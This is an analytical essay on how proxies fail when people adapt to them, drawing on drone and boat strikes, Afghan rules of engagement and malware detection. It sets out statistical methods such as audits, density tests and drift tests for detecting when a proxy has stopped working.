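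The troops said that if a man left a Taliban hideout after shooting broke out, they could not fire at him unless they saw him with a weapon or had watched him drop one. A fighter could therefore shoot at them, put down his gun and walk away, perhaps towards a store of weapons elsewhere. A 20-year-old Marine said that his platoon had repeatedly seen men drop their guns into ditches and walk off to blend in with civilians. An Afghan colonel said that militants had fled from his troops into a village and hidden their weapons "so they became 'civilians'", after which his men could neither kill nor arrest them.

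The details of the rules were secret, but the troops believed the Taliban knew them well. This is plausible, because fighters could see when soldiers held their fire. Fighters could also appear unarmed with little trouble, since a man who leaves a rifle in a ditch may be able to collect it later.

The testimony is good evidence that some men dropped or hid their weapons, since both Marines and an Afghan officer reported this. It doesn't show how often this happened, which the Associated Press acknowledged was unclear, or that the rules were the reason. Guerrillas hid among civilians in many earlier wars, and a man facing thousands of Marines has good reason to get rid of a gun whatever their rules are. The witnesses also had an interest in looser rules, which would have made their own work less dangerous.

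Some of the men who dropped their guns may not have been fighters, since a farmer with a rifle has the same reason to put it down when foreign troops approach. If farmers and fighters dropped their guns at the same rate, a visible weapon would be as precise a sign of a fighter as before, but it would identify a smaller share of fighters. To show that the sign had stopped working, someone would have had to find out who the unarmed men were and how many fighters had carried weapons openly before the rules changed.

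The soldiers also wanted to target a somewhat different category of people than the rules covered. They wanted to stop members of the Taliban, while the rules, according to a NATO spokesman, required troops to consider whether a person who had shot in their direction was still a danger to them. A fighter who has thrown away his gun is still a fighter, but he is less of an immediate danger. Letting him go may therefore have been correct under the rules, unless he was going to fetch another weapon.

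NATO accepted that the rules put its troops at greater risk, arguing that civilian deaths would bring the insurgents more recruits and prolong the war. A United Nations report found that total civilian deaths rose to 2,412 in 2009, the highest of the war so far, but that deaths attributed to allied forces fell by nearly 30% as a result of McChrystal's rules.

Other signs could still mislead the troops. During the offensive, a young man ran towards a group of Marines and kept running despite a shouted warning, a flare and a warning shot, so they shot him dead. Their officers said he seemed to have been mentally ill and to have panicked in the gunfire. Their commander said, "Sadly, everything was done right". Ignoring a warning is a good sign of an attacker only if people who are not attackers can understand the warning and are calm enough to obey it.

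### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

Less than a week after that report, on 21 February 2010, American special forces and Afghan troops landed before dawn near Kohd, a village in Uruzgan province. The crew of an American gunship spotted three vehicles a few miles to the north. Intercepted radio messages suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering for an attack, but only their location connected the vehicles to the messages. At 8:46 a.m., American helicopters began to destroy all three vehicles.

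The passengers were civilians. Elders from their villages named 23 dead, while the US military counted 15 or 16. They were Hazaras, an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and had travelled together and in the dark because their route crossed Taliban territory.

The military justified this strike as self-defence in a declared war, so it was not a CIA signature strike. But the people who watched the vehicles did not know who was inside and judged them by signs similar to those used in signature strikes. The transcripts of their conversations, which Holder (2021) analysed in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, are the only detailed public record of a drone crew at work during a live operation.

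The rules of engagement allowed a strike if the vehicles showed "hostile intent". The soldier on the ground who coordinated the aircraft had made up his mind before the Predator drone arrived. He said at 4:55 a.m. that the vehicles were "bad" and that the team would have to work on getting "enough to engage". The gunship's crew could not see any weapons, so the soldier asked the drone's crew in Nevada to look for some with their better camera.

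At 5:29 the drone pilot wondered whether one of the men was holding something across his chest. The pilot couldn't tell from the picture, and said that men there had lately been wrapping their weapons in their clothes so that nobody could identify them. About an hour later, the passengers got out to pray, and the crew and a team of image analysts in Florida agreed that they could see two rifles. During the morning, the crew reported three rifles. After the strike, they used the camera to search the wreckage for weapons and found none.

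The pilot's remark about hidden weapons is illogical. If 60% of fighters and 20% of civilians show a rifle, as in the example above, then 40% of fighters and 80% of civilians do not, so seeing no rifle should halve the odds that a man is a fighter. If fighters have learned to hide their rifles and only 20% still show one, seeing no rifle leaves the odds unchanged. It raises them only if fighters show rifles less often than civilians do, and in that case seeing a rifle should lower them. The crew treated both a visible rifle and the absence of one as signs of guilt, so neither could have counted in the passengers' favour.

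Fighters in Afghanistan did hide weapons, if the accounts from Marjah are right. Knowing that a sign has become less reliable is a reason to give it less weight, but the crew used this knowledge to explain away the evidence against their belief.

The crew also looked for "military-aged males", or MAMs. The term did not appear in the rules of engagement, and according to Zenko, US military doctrine does not define it. The category could be very wide. In unsecured parts of Afghanistan, forces could require biometric scans of all "fighting-age" males, meaning those aged 15 to 70.

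At 5:37 the analysts in Florida reported at least one child near a vehicle. The pilot asked why they were so quick to report children but not rifles, and said that a child who was helping a military-aged male (MAM) was guilty. Two hours later, he told the soldier on the ground that the analysts saw 21 MAMs and two "possible children", although the analysts had not used the word "possible" in their original report. The soldier asked whether they were teenagers or toddlers. Within two minutes, everyone involved had agreed to call them adolescents, although, as Holder points out, nothing on the ground had changed. The soldier remarked that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon is just as dangerous.

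The crew interpreted other behaviour in the same way. When the passengers prayed, the pilot said, "that's what they do". Almost everyone in Afghanistan is Muslim, so praying is about as common among civilians as among the Taliban. The vehicles drove west, away from the village, for almost three hours, and the team described this as flanking, a manoeuvre to attack from the side. The vehicles were 21 km from the village when the helicopters fired.

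In Holder's account, the drone crew's task was to find the signs that the rules required, so they concentrated on those and never seriously asked who the passengers were. He doesn't argue that they knew they were watching civilians. The officials who falsified poverty scores in Colombia also adjusted the recorded facts to fit a rule, but they presumably knew what they were doing, whereas the drone crew seem to have believed their own descriptions. In both cases, the people who applied the rule, rather than those they applied it to, made the sign unreliable.

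The US military's investigation found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement. However, it concluded that the strike went against the intent of McChrystal's directive, and that it might not have happened if the drone crew had passed on everything the analysts reported.

One disaster cannot show how often such mistakes happen, especially one that became public because it went so badly wrong. Holder acknowledges that there are no comparable records of other operations, but he notes that the investigators treated much of the crew's behaviour as normal practice.

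### Counting the dead as combatants

In 2012 the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved after their deaths that they were innocent. Counterterrorism officials called this simple logic, because people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda member, were "probably up to no good". An unnamed official in the intelligence community later gave The Intercept a similar account, in which analysts labelled such men as enemies killed in action. The office of the US director of national intelligence said in 2016 that it did not consider all military-age males near a target to be combatants.

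The officials were arguing from base rates. Most men who travel with an al-Qaeda commander may well be fighters, though this is much less likely to be true of most men in a whole district. Such an estimate can be a reasonable part of the decision to attack, but it is an error to use it again afterwards to record who died, because that record has to be independent of the proxy. Under this rule, the same sign that helped to select a man as a target was also taken as proof that he had been a legitimate one.

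Suppose strikes kill 100 men, 70 of them fighters, and evidence eventually clears one in ten of the other 30. The fighters then learn to avoid the signature, and only 20 of the next 100 men killed are fighters.

| | Fighters killed | Others killed | Others later cleared | True precision | Recorded precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fighters adapt | 70 | 30 | 3 | 70% | 97% |
| After fighters adapt | 20 | 80 | 8 | 20% | 92% |

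True precision falls by 50 points, but the official record shows a fall of five, which could easily be chance, so the people in charge would see no reason to change the signature. Banks that block a payment also lose the chance to see whether it was fraudulent, but the customer can at least complain.

Independent observers could do little to correct the count of civilian deaths from drone strikes in Pakistan. International Crisis Group's *Drones* (2013) explains that both the Pakistani military and the militants kept researchers out of the areas where most strikes took place. Researchers therefore relied on media reports, which depended largely on anonymous American and Pakistani sources who had reasons to understate or exaggerate civilian deaths. The group asked the United States to stop counting military-aged men as combatants by default.

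### What the strikes achieved in Pakistan

Strikes can damage an armed group even if the signs used to choose targets are imprecise. In *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir uses interviews, fieldwork and data on violence to study the campaign from 2004 to 2014. He found that after the United States expanded its surveillance and targeting in 2008, al-Qaeda and the Pakistan Taliban lost bases, suffered growing desertions and split into factions. In related research, he and Dylan Moore found that violence by the two groups fell substantially during the drone programme in Waziristan, a border region.

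Fear caused much of the damage. Both groups cut back on routine movement and communication, and their members suspected each other of spying for the Americans. A fighter who adapts by putting down his rifle loses little if he can pick it up again, but a group that stops holding training camps or moving in convoys loses some of its ability to fight. Part of the response was therefore closer to improvement than to gaming, since the groups became less dangerous as well as harder to see.

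Civilians changed their behaviour too. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, whose study of civilian deaths is discussed below, cite an interview in which a resident of the border region said people avoided visiting each other's homes and mixing with strangers because they could not tell who might be a target.

Mir did not separate signature strikes from personality strikes, so his results do not show how accurate the signatures were or how much of the damage came from attacks on unidentified people. Killing a few known commanders might have frightened the rest almost as much.

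The International Crisis Group agreed that the campaign had killed many senior militants, which it called a hard blow. But it attributed scores of civilian deaths partly to signature strikes, and asked the United States to halt these strikes. It argued that militant groups could still regroup and recruit as long as they had safe havens in Pakistan, and that signature strikes in particular might turn local people against the United States. Human rights organisations objected to the secrecy as well as the deaths.

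Mir's evidence on recruitment is more direct. Surviving mid-level members of the two groups told him about desertions and shortages of men rather than an influx of angry recruits, and he found no tangible increase in local recruitment. These interviews cannot rule out effects elsewhere, and survivors may have reasons to tell a particular story. Mir concludes that if civilian deaths do not make strikes less effective, the case for preventing them must be moral.

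Obama announced a stricter standard in May 2013 for strikes outside declared war zones. It required near certainty that the target had been correctly identified and that no civilians would die. The target also had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. In *Double Standards*, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021) estimated the standard's effect in Pakistan, using strike records that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had compiled from news reports and official statements. Officials told them the standard had come into use well before the announcement, so they dated the change to July 2011.

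| | Before July 2011 | From July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes per month | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Civilian deaths per month | 11.9 | 1.7 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of the dead not reported as civilians | 69% | 95% |

The third row follows from the study's totals. Fewer strikes account for only part of the improvement. If each strike had still killed 2.3 civilians, the monthly average would have fallen to about 7 instead of 1.7.

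A gradual trend, such as better cameras, could also improve the averages, so Raman and colleagues looked for a sudden drop in July 2011. They estimated a drop of about 12 civilian deaths a month, but the estimate is uncertain. With their more cautious method of calculating errors, the probability of getting a result at least this large by chance was 7%. With four years of data on either side instead of 22 months, the estimated drop was about 8.5 deaths a month and the probability was 14%. They found no sudden drop when they analysed individual strikes rather than months. They had also chosen July 2011 partly because a statistical search found a break in the data there, which makes a drop at that date more likely to look significant.

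The counting rule may also have distorted these figures. If officials described dead men of military age as militants and newspapers repeated this, the "95%" is too high. Such labelling would not make the figures improve after 2011 unless it became more common or the strikes killed fewer women and children, whom it does not cover. Recorded child deaths did fall, from 3.6 a month to 0.1, which is harder to explain by relabelling and supports the view that the strikes became safer for civilians.

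Raman and colleagues say the standard shifted the burden of proof from signatures to positive identification. It also brought closer legal review and more attention to estimates of who else might die, so the fall in deaths does not measure how much harm signatures alone had caused.

Mir found that the damage to the armed groups lasted until 2014, about three years after the targeting standard became stricter in July 2011. The groups evidently did not recover quickly under the new standard, though their earlier losses may have been enough to keep them weak. But Mir lists strict targeting rules among the reasons the United States struggled in Yemen. The evidence is not enough to tell how much less effective the campaign in Pakistan would have been without signature strikes.

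### Speedboats

On 2 September 2025, US forces sank a boat in international waters off Venezuela and killed 11 people. President Donald Trump said the boat was carrying drugs to the United States and the dead belonged to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that his government classes as a terrorist organisation. US strikes on boats have continued in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. One on 5 December 2026 killed two people and brought the death toll to at least 248, according to Associated Press reports in Jamaica Gleaner's *US military kills two in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026) and CBS News' *U.S. military destroys alleged drug boat in Caribbean Sea, killing 2 people* (2026). The Hill counts at least 74 strikes and 250 deaths, according to Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026).

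The government has not published its criteria. After the December strike, US Southern Command said the target was a "go-fast vessel", a type of speedboat, on an established trafficking route, and that "confirmed intelligence" had revealed its involvement in the drug trade. The command posted a video of the explosion but no evidence of drugs. It usually mentions known smuggling routes in its statements about strikes.

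It is therefore unclear whether these are signature strikes. If the intelligence includes an intercepted call about a particular shipment, for example, the type of boat and the route are supporting details. If it consists mainly of a sighting of a fast boat on a suspicious course, the boat type and route are proxies in the same sense as a convoy in Pakistan. At least two lawsuits dispute the government's account of who was on board, one by Ecuadorian fishermen who survived a strike and one by relatives of two Trinidadians who died in another.

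A strike also destroys most of the evidence. A coastguard crew that boards a boat can check it for drugs, question the people aboard and examine their phones. If the crew was wrong about the boat, there is a record of the mistake. According to *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Spokesman-Review, the campaign is undermining traditional investigative methods.

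The same investigation described an assessment by the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). A longer extract appears in Inland News Today's *Deadly U.S. boat strikes have failed to curb cocaine supply* (2026). Two months after the first strike, DEA analysts saw disrupted smuggling routes, higher cocaine prices and more drug-related violence. Prices later returned to their earlier levels. They concluded that traffickers had adapted by using larger boats as well as speedboats and by staying close to coasts, where US forces are less likely to fire. Curaçao Chronicle's *U.S. Drug Boat Campaign Disrupts Routes but Fails to Stop Cocaine Flow* also mentions a shift to aircraft.

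Other evidence on supply supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Oyer (2026), in *Drug cartels adapt as US boat strikes fail to curb cocaine, fentanyl*, reports that cocaine cost $60 to $100 a gram in mid-2026, about the same as before the first strike. Cocaine seizures were on course to fall by 5.4% over the year. Both supporters and critics of the strikes treat seizures as a proxy for smuggling, but seizures could fall because traffickers send less or because they have become better at avoiding searches.

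The government says it is in an armed conflict with the cartels, and the Pentagon says its operations comply with the law of armed conflict. Democratic politicians and military law scholars call the strikes extrajudicial killings. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the campaign was disrupting terrorist organisations as intended. He did not deny that traffickers had adapted, but argued that they have done so for decades and that their adaptation shows the pressure is causing them "systemic friction".

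A rule that forces people into slower or more expensive methods can be useful even if nobody is caught, as with the training camps in Pakistan. But if the new methods cost traffickers much more, cocaine should have become more expensive or harder to find. The price rise in late 2025 suggests that the new methods did cost more at first, and the later fall suggests that traffickers found cheaper ones. Prices are an imperfect test, since growing production could have hidden a lasting rise in transport costs.

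If traffickers have moved away from speedboats on the old routes, the speedboats still there may more often be innocent. This is an inference from the reported change in behaviour, and no published study has measured it. Suppose 1,000 speedboats a month use a route and 100 of them carry drugs. If the traffickers using 70 of those 100 switch to other vessels or routes and nobody else changes, the share of speedboats carrying drugs on that route falls from 10% to about 3%.

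The inference could be wrong for two reasons. Fishermen may also be staying away, since they have at least as much reason to fear a strike, and if they left at the same rate as traffickers, the traffickers' share of the traffic would not change. The mix of traffic on the route would also matter much less if the military chooses its targets from intelligence about individual boats, as it may.

The strikes appear to have slowed, but their pace alone does not show why. *Timeline of US Strikes Against Alleged Drug Boats* (Doherty, 2025, updated through August 2026) lists 67 strikes by 23 August, only one of them after 21 June. Together with The Hill's total, this suggests about 66 strikes in the first ten months and eight in the next five and a half. The military may have found fewer boats that fit its criteria because trafficking had fallen, traffickers had changed boats, or the military had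 become more careful or turned to other operations.

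## How to tell that a proxy has stopped working

Most institutions already count how many cases they flag and how many of those flags prove correct, but neither count is enough to tell whether a proxy still works. Both can change in the same way whether targets have reformed or learned to hide, as in the worked example in the first section. Precision, the share of flags that prove correct, can even hold steady while the number of missed cases grows.

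Good precision can also hide very poor recall. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) trained MaMaDroid, a program that detects malicious apps, on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from 2015 and 2016. The detector's monthly precision averaged 77%, which would reassure a company that checks only its alerts, but its recall averaged 20%. Over the two years it raised 274 false alarms and missed 5,689 malicious apps.

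### Random audits

To count misses, an institution needs a random audit sample of flagged and unflagged cases when the rule starts, and another one later. The number of cases it has to investigate in each period is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of targets in the two periods. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the "power") of detecting a change of the assumed size. The table applies the formula to the worked example.

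| | Flagged cases | Unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Targets at launch | 80 of 278 (28.8%) | 20 of 9,722 (0.21%) |
| Targets after 60 drop the sign | 20 of 218 (9.2%) | 80 of 9,782 (0.82%) |
| *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) | 0.288 | 0.0102 |
| (*p*₁ − *p*₂)² | 0.0384 | 0.0000375 |
| Cases to audit in each period | About 60 | About 2,100 |

It takes about 60 audited cases to detect the fall in precision and about 2,100 to detect the rise in misses, because targets are so rare among unflagged people. An audit of 2,100 unflagged people would find about four targets at launch and 17 later. The formula assumes that each sample is a small part of its group. The samples here are too large for that assumption, and correcting for this lowers the required sample sizes to about 50 and 1,750.

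Smaller changes are much harder to detect. If only 20 targets dropped the sign, misses would double, from 20 to 40. But even with the correction, the institution would have to investigate more than half of all unflagged people to have an 80% chance of noticing the increase.

The same audit can be used to estimate recall. If 17 of 2,100 sampled unflagged cases are targets, there are about 80 targets among all 9,782 unflagged cases. If five or six of 60 sampled flagged cases are targets, there are about 20 among all 218 flagged cases. The rule therefore catches about 20 of every 100 targets.

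Auditing 2,100 apps by hand would take an average company more than five working weeks, based on an estimate of 80 apps a day cited by Pendlebury and colleagues. When the cases are people, the audit also intrudes on more than 2,000 who have done nothing wrong. An institution can save effort by auditing more heavily in groups where it expects to have missed cases, such as people who narrowly avoided a flag, and giving each case from those groups less weight in the totals. But that expectation is usually based on the old signs, which successful evaders no longer show, so part of the sample should remain random.

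The auditors also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly classified one innocent person in 200 as a target, an audit of 2,100 unflagged cases at launch would count about ten innocent people as misses, more than twice the number of real misses in the sample.

### Crowding at a threshold

Some tests need no ground truth. If a rule has a cutoff on a score, people who adapt tend to end up just on the favourable side of it. McCrary (2007), in *Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design*, compares this to a doctor who sends heart patients at random to two waiting rooms, planning to give a drug to one room and a placebo to the other. If patients find out, the drug room will become crowded. His density test measures the crowding in four steps:

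1. Divide the scores into narrow bands, none of which crosses the cutoff, and count the people in each.
2. Fit a smooth trend to the counts on each side separately, giving the most weight to the bands nearest the cutoff.
3. Extend both trends to the cutoff and calculate *θ* = ln(height just above) − ln(height just below).
4. Check whether *θ* is further from zero than chance would explain.

If the trends reach the cutoff at 600 families above and 1,200 below, *θ* is −0.69. McCrary tried the test on elections to the US House of Representatives, where campaigns cannot control the exact result, and found no jump at 50% of the vote. He then found strong evidence of manipulation in votes inside the House, where members can make deals and see afterwards who kept them. Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma later developed a version that does not need the bands and has the analyst choose one technical setting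 instead of two.

The test is good at detecting manipulation like that behind the jump at 47 in Colombia, but it misses changes far from the cutoff. The Colombian municipality that gave about 45,000 people a score of 31 added nothing to the crowding at 47. The test also misses changes that cancel out. In McCrary's hypothetical example, teachers fail some pupils who narrowly passed an exam, because summer school would help them, and pass an equal number who narrowly failed, so the scores show no crowding.

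A significant jump also does not show that the proxy has become less accurate. The families who moved below the cutoff may be ones the formula had wrongly excluded, as some in Georgia may have been.

Finding no significant jump is weak reassurance when the sample is small. With 12 families just below a cutoff and six just above, *θ* would again be −0.69, but such a gap could easily arise by chance. Fitzgerald (2024) therefore tested whether researchers' data could rule out a large jump, rather than whether they showed one. He ran 45 tests with data from 36 publications, and in over 44% of the tests he could not rule out an upward jump of 50%.

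### Comparison groups

Many proxies have no cutoff on a score, and a sign can become rarer for reasons unrelated to the rule. An institution can check for this by measuring the sign somewhere it has no consequences, as Camacho and Conover did with household surveys in Colombia. The estimate is then

effect of the rule = change where the rule applies − change where it does not

Suppose the share of people who show a sign falls from 2.8% to 2.2% in a city with the rule, and from 2.8% to 2.6% in a similar city without it. If the two cities would otherwise have changed in the same way, the rule accounts for 0.4 percentage points of the first city's 0.6-point fall.

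People in the comparison group may adapt too, as the Indonesian households with televisions did, which makes the effect look smaller than it is. The effect will look too large if offenders move to the other city and keep showing the sign there.

Choosing the comparison group at random removes the doubt about whether the two groups were alike to begin with. One way is to exempt a few flagged cases at random without telling anyone. In the earlier payment example, a bank blocked 650 payments a month, of which 50 were fraudulent, but judging by its records, its precision appeared to be 85%. If the bank let through 60 of the 650 at random, it would find about five frauds and learn that its precision was actually around 8%. At the 2025 British average of £132 per case of remote-purchase fraud, the test would cost roughly £600.

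A secret exemption cannot show how much people have adapted, because exempt people don't know they are exempt and behave like everyone else. To measure adaptation, an institution has to announce the exemption and make it large enough to give people a reason to change their behavior. A fraudster won't change a method that works everywhere just because a few customers are exempt, and attackers likewise had no reason to respond to Facebook's small trials. Exempting whole periods or regions works better, similar to how the Indonesian experiment varied the questionnaire by province.

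Any exemption means accepting some harm that the rule might have prevented. This is easiest to justify when the harm is small and reversible and the institution pays for it, as when a bank refunds a customer, though the bank should still exclude large payments from the exemption. Paying a random group without applying a poverty test costs money, but refusing benefits to a random group of qualifying families would be much harder to defend. In a signature strike, no one could justify firing on people who do not show the sign to learn who they were. An armed force could ethically test the sign only by holding fire on people who show it and trying to identify them.

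### Before and after publication

When an institution publishes its rule, or a newspaper does, analysts can project the sign's earlier trend and look for a break after the publication date. The test is more convincing if they also track signs that received no publicity, as researchers did when "delve" became notorious as a mark of AI-written text.

This method works badly when a rule leaks gradually or when something else changes at the same time. It can also miss people who adapt before the institution sees them. *Trident* (2026) cites research that found that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools, read the results and change the code until no tool flags it. The finished program reaches its victims without the old sign, so their detectors have no earlier version to compare it with. The sign becomes rarer only as new programs replace older ones, possibly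 long after the developers adapted.

### Drift tests on inputs

Statistical drift tests compare recent data with earlier data and give a warning when the two differ by more than chance would explain. They examine only the inputs, such as payments or apps, and do not require labels showing which ones belong to the target category. An institution can therefore run them every day, even when labels arrive weeks late.

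Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, tested three such methods on 23,190 samples of Android malware, which they sorted by date into batches of 50:

- Maximum mean discrepancy compares how similar samples are within each batch with how similar they are across two batches.
- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of one batch and counts how much of the next falls outside it.
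- Clustering sorts two neighbouring batches into groups and looks for a change in how clearly the groups separate.

The researchers trained classifiers to tell one family of malware from another. A neural network trained only once was right 82% of the time, and one retrained at every batch was right 97% of the time. One retrained only after a warning from the clustering method was right 95% of the time, with less than half as many retrainings. The one-class method generally did even better.

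These are best-case results. The researchers tuned the classifiers on the test data, which they acknowledge gives an upper bound, and chose the warning thresholds by how well they worked on the same data. Each batch also contained only one family, so someone had to identify the family before running the test. A company monitoring a mixture of harmless apps and unknown malware would have a harder task.

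However well it is tuned, a drift test on inputs can also miss a proxy's collapse completely. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, distinguish three kinds of change: in how common the features are, in the base rate, and in what a given set of features implies about the category. A test on inputs measures only the first directly, so, like a count of flags, it cannot show whether targets have reformed or are hiding. Suppose in the worked example that 60 targets drop the sign while 60 non-targets acquire it. The number of people with the sign stays at 278, so a test on that sign gives no warning, although precision falls from 29% to 7%.

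The opposite mistake, treating a change in the inputs as proof that the proxy has stopped working, is probably more common. Christmas shopping changes the inputs to a bank's system every year, whether or not the system becomes less accurate.

### Testing in time order

To judge how quickly malware detectors decay, researchers had to stop mixing older and newer apps across the training and test sets. They usually shuffled a collection of apps, trained on most of it and tested on the rest, so a detector could learn from a 2016 version of a malicious program and get credit for recognising the 2015 version. Pendlebury and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test: all training apps must be older than all test apps, malicious and harmless test apps must come from the same period, and the test must contain a realistic share of malware.

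They applied these conditions to 129,728 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. The table gives the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either precision or recall is low.

| Detector | Shuffled apps | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |

The share of malware mattered as much as the time order of the apps. When 90% of the apps in both training and testing were malicious, MaMaDroid scored 0.96 even when tested on newer apps than it was trained on. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.95 on such a test, so the test could hardly reveal a problem.

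The drop from 0.91 to 0.58 overstates how much Drebin decayed, because Drebin would never have scored 0.91 on apps newer than its training data. A company that used the shuffled score as its baseline would later mistake part of this original gap for decay. Changes in harmless software also contribute to the decay. Pendlebury and colleagues measured the total loss and did not try to separate deliberate evasion from other causes.

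Retraining does not guarantee stable results either, according to the extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024).

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) reports a seemingly more encouraging result. Its detector, which is based on a language model, kept detecting malware well for nine months without retraining. In a comparison detector's worst month, that detector found 84% of the malware and the new one found 92%. However, the language model was released after all the malware in the test appeared, so its training data may have included the samples or reports about them. If so, the test has the same flaw as shuffling. On malware from another source, the new detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones, but it missed about half of the malware at its original thresholds. Recall can therefore fall sharply on new data even if the underlying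 signs are still informative, and a new threshold may be enough to restore it.

### Setting aside unfamiliar cases

Time-ordered tests show how fast a detector decayed, but only once the true labels are available. Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, tried to give a warning earlier, by checking whether each new case resembles the data the detector learned from. Transcend takes the category that the detector has assigned, such as "harmless", and calculates

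*p* = past examples of that category at least as unusual as the new case / all past examples of that category

If only three of 1,000 earlier harmless apps were at least as unusual as the new one, *p* is 0.3%. Transcend sets a threshold for each category and sends cases with a *p* below it to a human analyst. A growing number of such cases is a sign that the detector is out of date.

The detector's own confidence is a poor substitute for *p*, because it compares only the categories the detector knows. Jordaney (2019), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Evolving Threats*, left one family of Windows malware, Tracur, out of the training data. The detector still assigned some Tracur samples to another family with a probability above 50%, although their *p* values were all close to zero. Jordaney also trained an Android detector on one collection of apps and ran it on another, where Transcend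 set aside 2,386 malicious and 241 harmless apps.

Barbero and colleagues criticised the original work for biased experiments and for needing too much computing to be practical. They developed versions that need less computing, called Transcendent, and tested them on five years of apps.

Setting cases aside creates a lot of work for analysts and does not always help. Pendlebury and colleagues tried a simpler version that used the detectors' own probabilities. It raised Drebin's average F1 score from 0.58 to 0.72 but left analysts 10,283 apps to examine, which would take more than six months at 80 a day. With MaMaDroid, it set aside 3,595 apps, and the score fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

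In the most thorough recent test, *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) replayed Android apps from July 2022 to December 2024 and compared 16 combinations of a detector and a measure of its uncertainty. Each month, the detectors learned from 400 correctly labelled apps. All 16 combinations still became less accurate, losing between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month on a scale of 0 to 100.

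The measures of doubt were better than chance at finding the detectors' mistakes, but not by much. The 400 most doubtful apps contained 31% of a month's mistakes with the best measure and 17% with the worst, compared with about 12% for 400 apps chosen at random. Setting doubtful apps aside lowered the F1 score on the remaining ones in nine of the 16 cases, because it removed correct detections of malware faster than it removed mistakes.

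Transcendent improved the results most, by 6 to 7 points, but its warnings became less reliable over time. In its best version, the chance that a wrong decision looked more doubtful than a correct one fell from 71% in the first six months to 61% in the last six. Guessing would give 50%. An institution that relies on such warnings therefore has to audit them too.

Looking for unfamiliar apps may miss evasion. A method called CADE measures how far an app lies from the typical examples of each category. Among the 1% of apps it rated most familiar, 17% of the decisions were wrong, about twice the usual rate. We would expect this from malware that looks ordinary, but Herzog and colleagues studied drift in general and did not identify deliberate evasion, so the malware may not have been disguised on purpose. The detectors' decline was also specific to the main dataset. On three older ones, accuracy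 fell slowly, stayed level or improved.

### Adaptation or ordinary drift

Malware researchers usually call every kind of change "concept drift" because, as Barbero and colleagues explain, it is very hard to tell how much error each kind causes. Distinguishing adaptation from other changes still matters to an institution, because people who adapted to the last rule will probably adapt to the next one. Three patterns help to identify adaptation.

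Adaptation should start when people can learn about the rule, which may be well after the institution adopts it. In Colombia, the crowding appeared once officials had the formula, several years after interviews began. The timing could be a coincidence, so the evidence is stronger if the sign also becomes common again when the institution suspends the rule. Ordinary drift is unlikely to explain that reversal. However, slow adaptation can look like drift, especially when a trick spreads from person to person.

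The change should also be largest among those who gain most from it. Georgian households crowded only below the cutoff with the most money at stake. In Colombia, the people with most to gain included politicians in close elections, so analysts should look at those who apply a rule as well as those it applies to. But people with stronger incentives often differ in other ways too. A recession, for example, might hit families near a poverty cutoff hardest and change their answers without any dishonesty.

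Finally, people who adapt to a proxy will probably start with the features that are easiest to change. The table uses hypothetical figures to show the share of fraudulent payments that have each of three signs, at a bank that has started to block payments with those signs and at a similar bank that has not.

| Sign | Cost to change | Both banks before | Bank with the rule, after | Bank without the rule, after |
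|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual amount | Close to zero | 80% | 20% | 75% |
| Unfamiliar device | Moderate | 60% | 45% | 58% |
| Recipient linked to earlier frauds | High | 50% | 48% | 49% |

The three signs, ordered from easiest to hardest to change, became rarer by 55, 13 and 1 percentage points relative to the other bank. The comparison is necessary because features that are easy to change on purpose also change most easily for innocent reasons. For example, people can send more or fewer texts when phone companies change their prices. The figures must also come from a random audit, since frauds that the bank found by looking for a sign will nearly always show it.

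The order in which signs of fraud disappear can also help to distinguish evasion from deterrence. If unusual amounts become rare while payments to suspicious recipients continue as before, fraudsters have probably learned to change the amounts and are still using the same network of recipients. If all the signs decline together, fraudsters may have given up, moved to another bank or found a completely new method. Only an audit of unflagged payments can rule out a new method.

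## What to do when a proxy stops working

### Retraining

The usual response to a failing proxy is to retrain it on data from after people adapted. Many banks and social networks do this routinely. Retraining helps only if the new data come with recent labels. In the European card payments discussed earlier, a model retrained daily on labels that arrived 15 days late caught barely more fraudulent cards than a model that never changed.

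Even with perfect labels, people will respond to the new rule too. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied where repeated retraining leads and distinguished stable rules from optimal ones. A stable rule is the best fit to the data that results when people respond to it, so retraining returns the same rule. An optimal rule has the smallest error of any rule when each is measured after people have responded to it.

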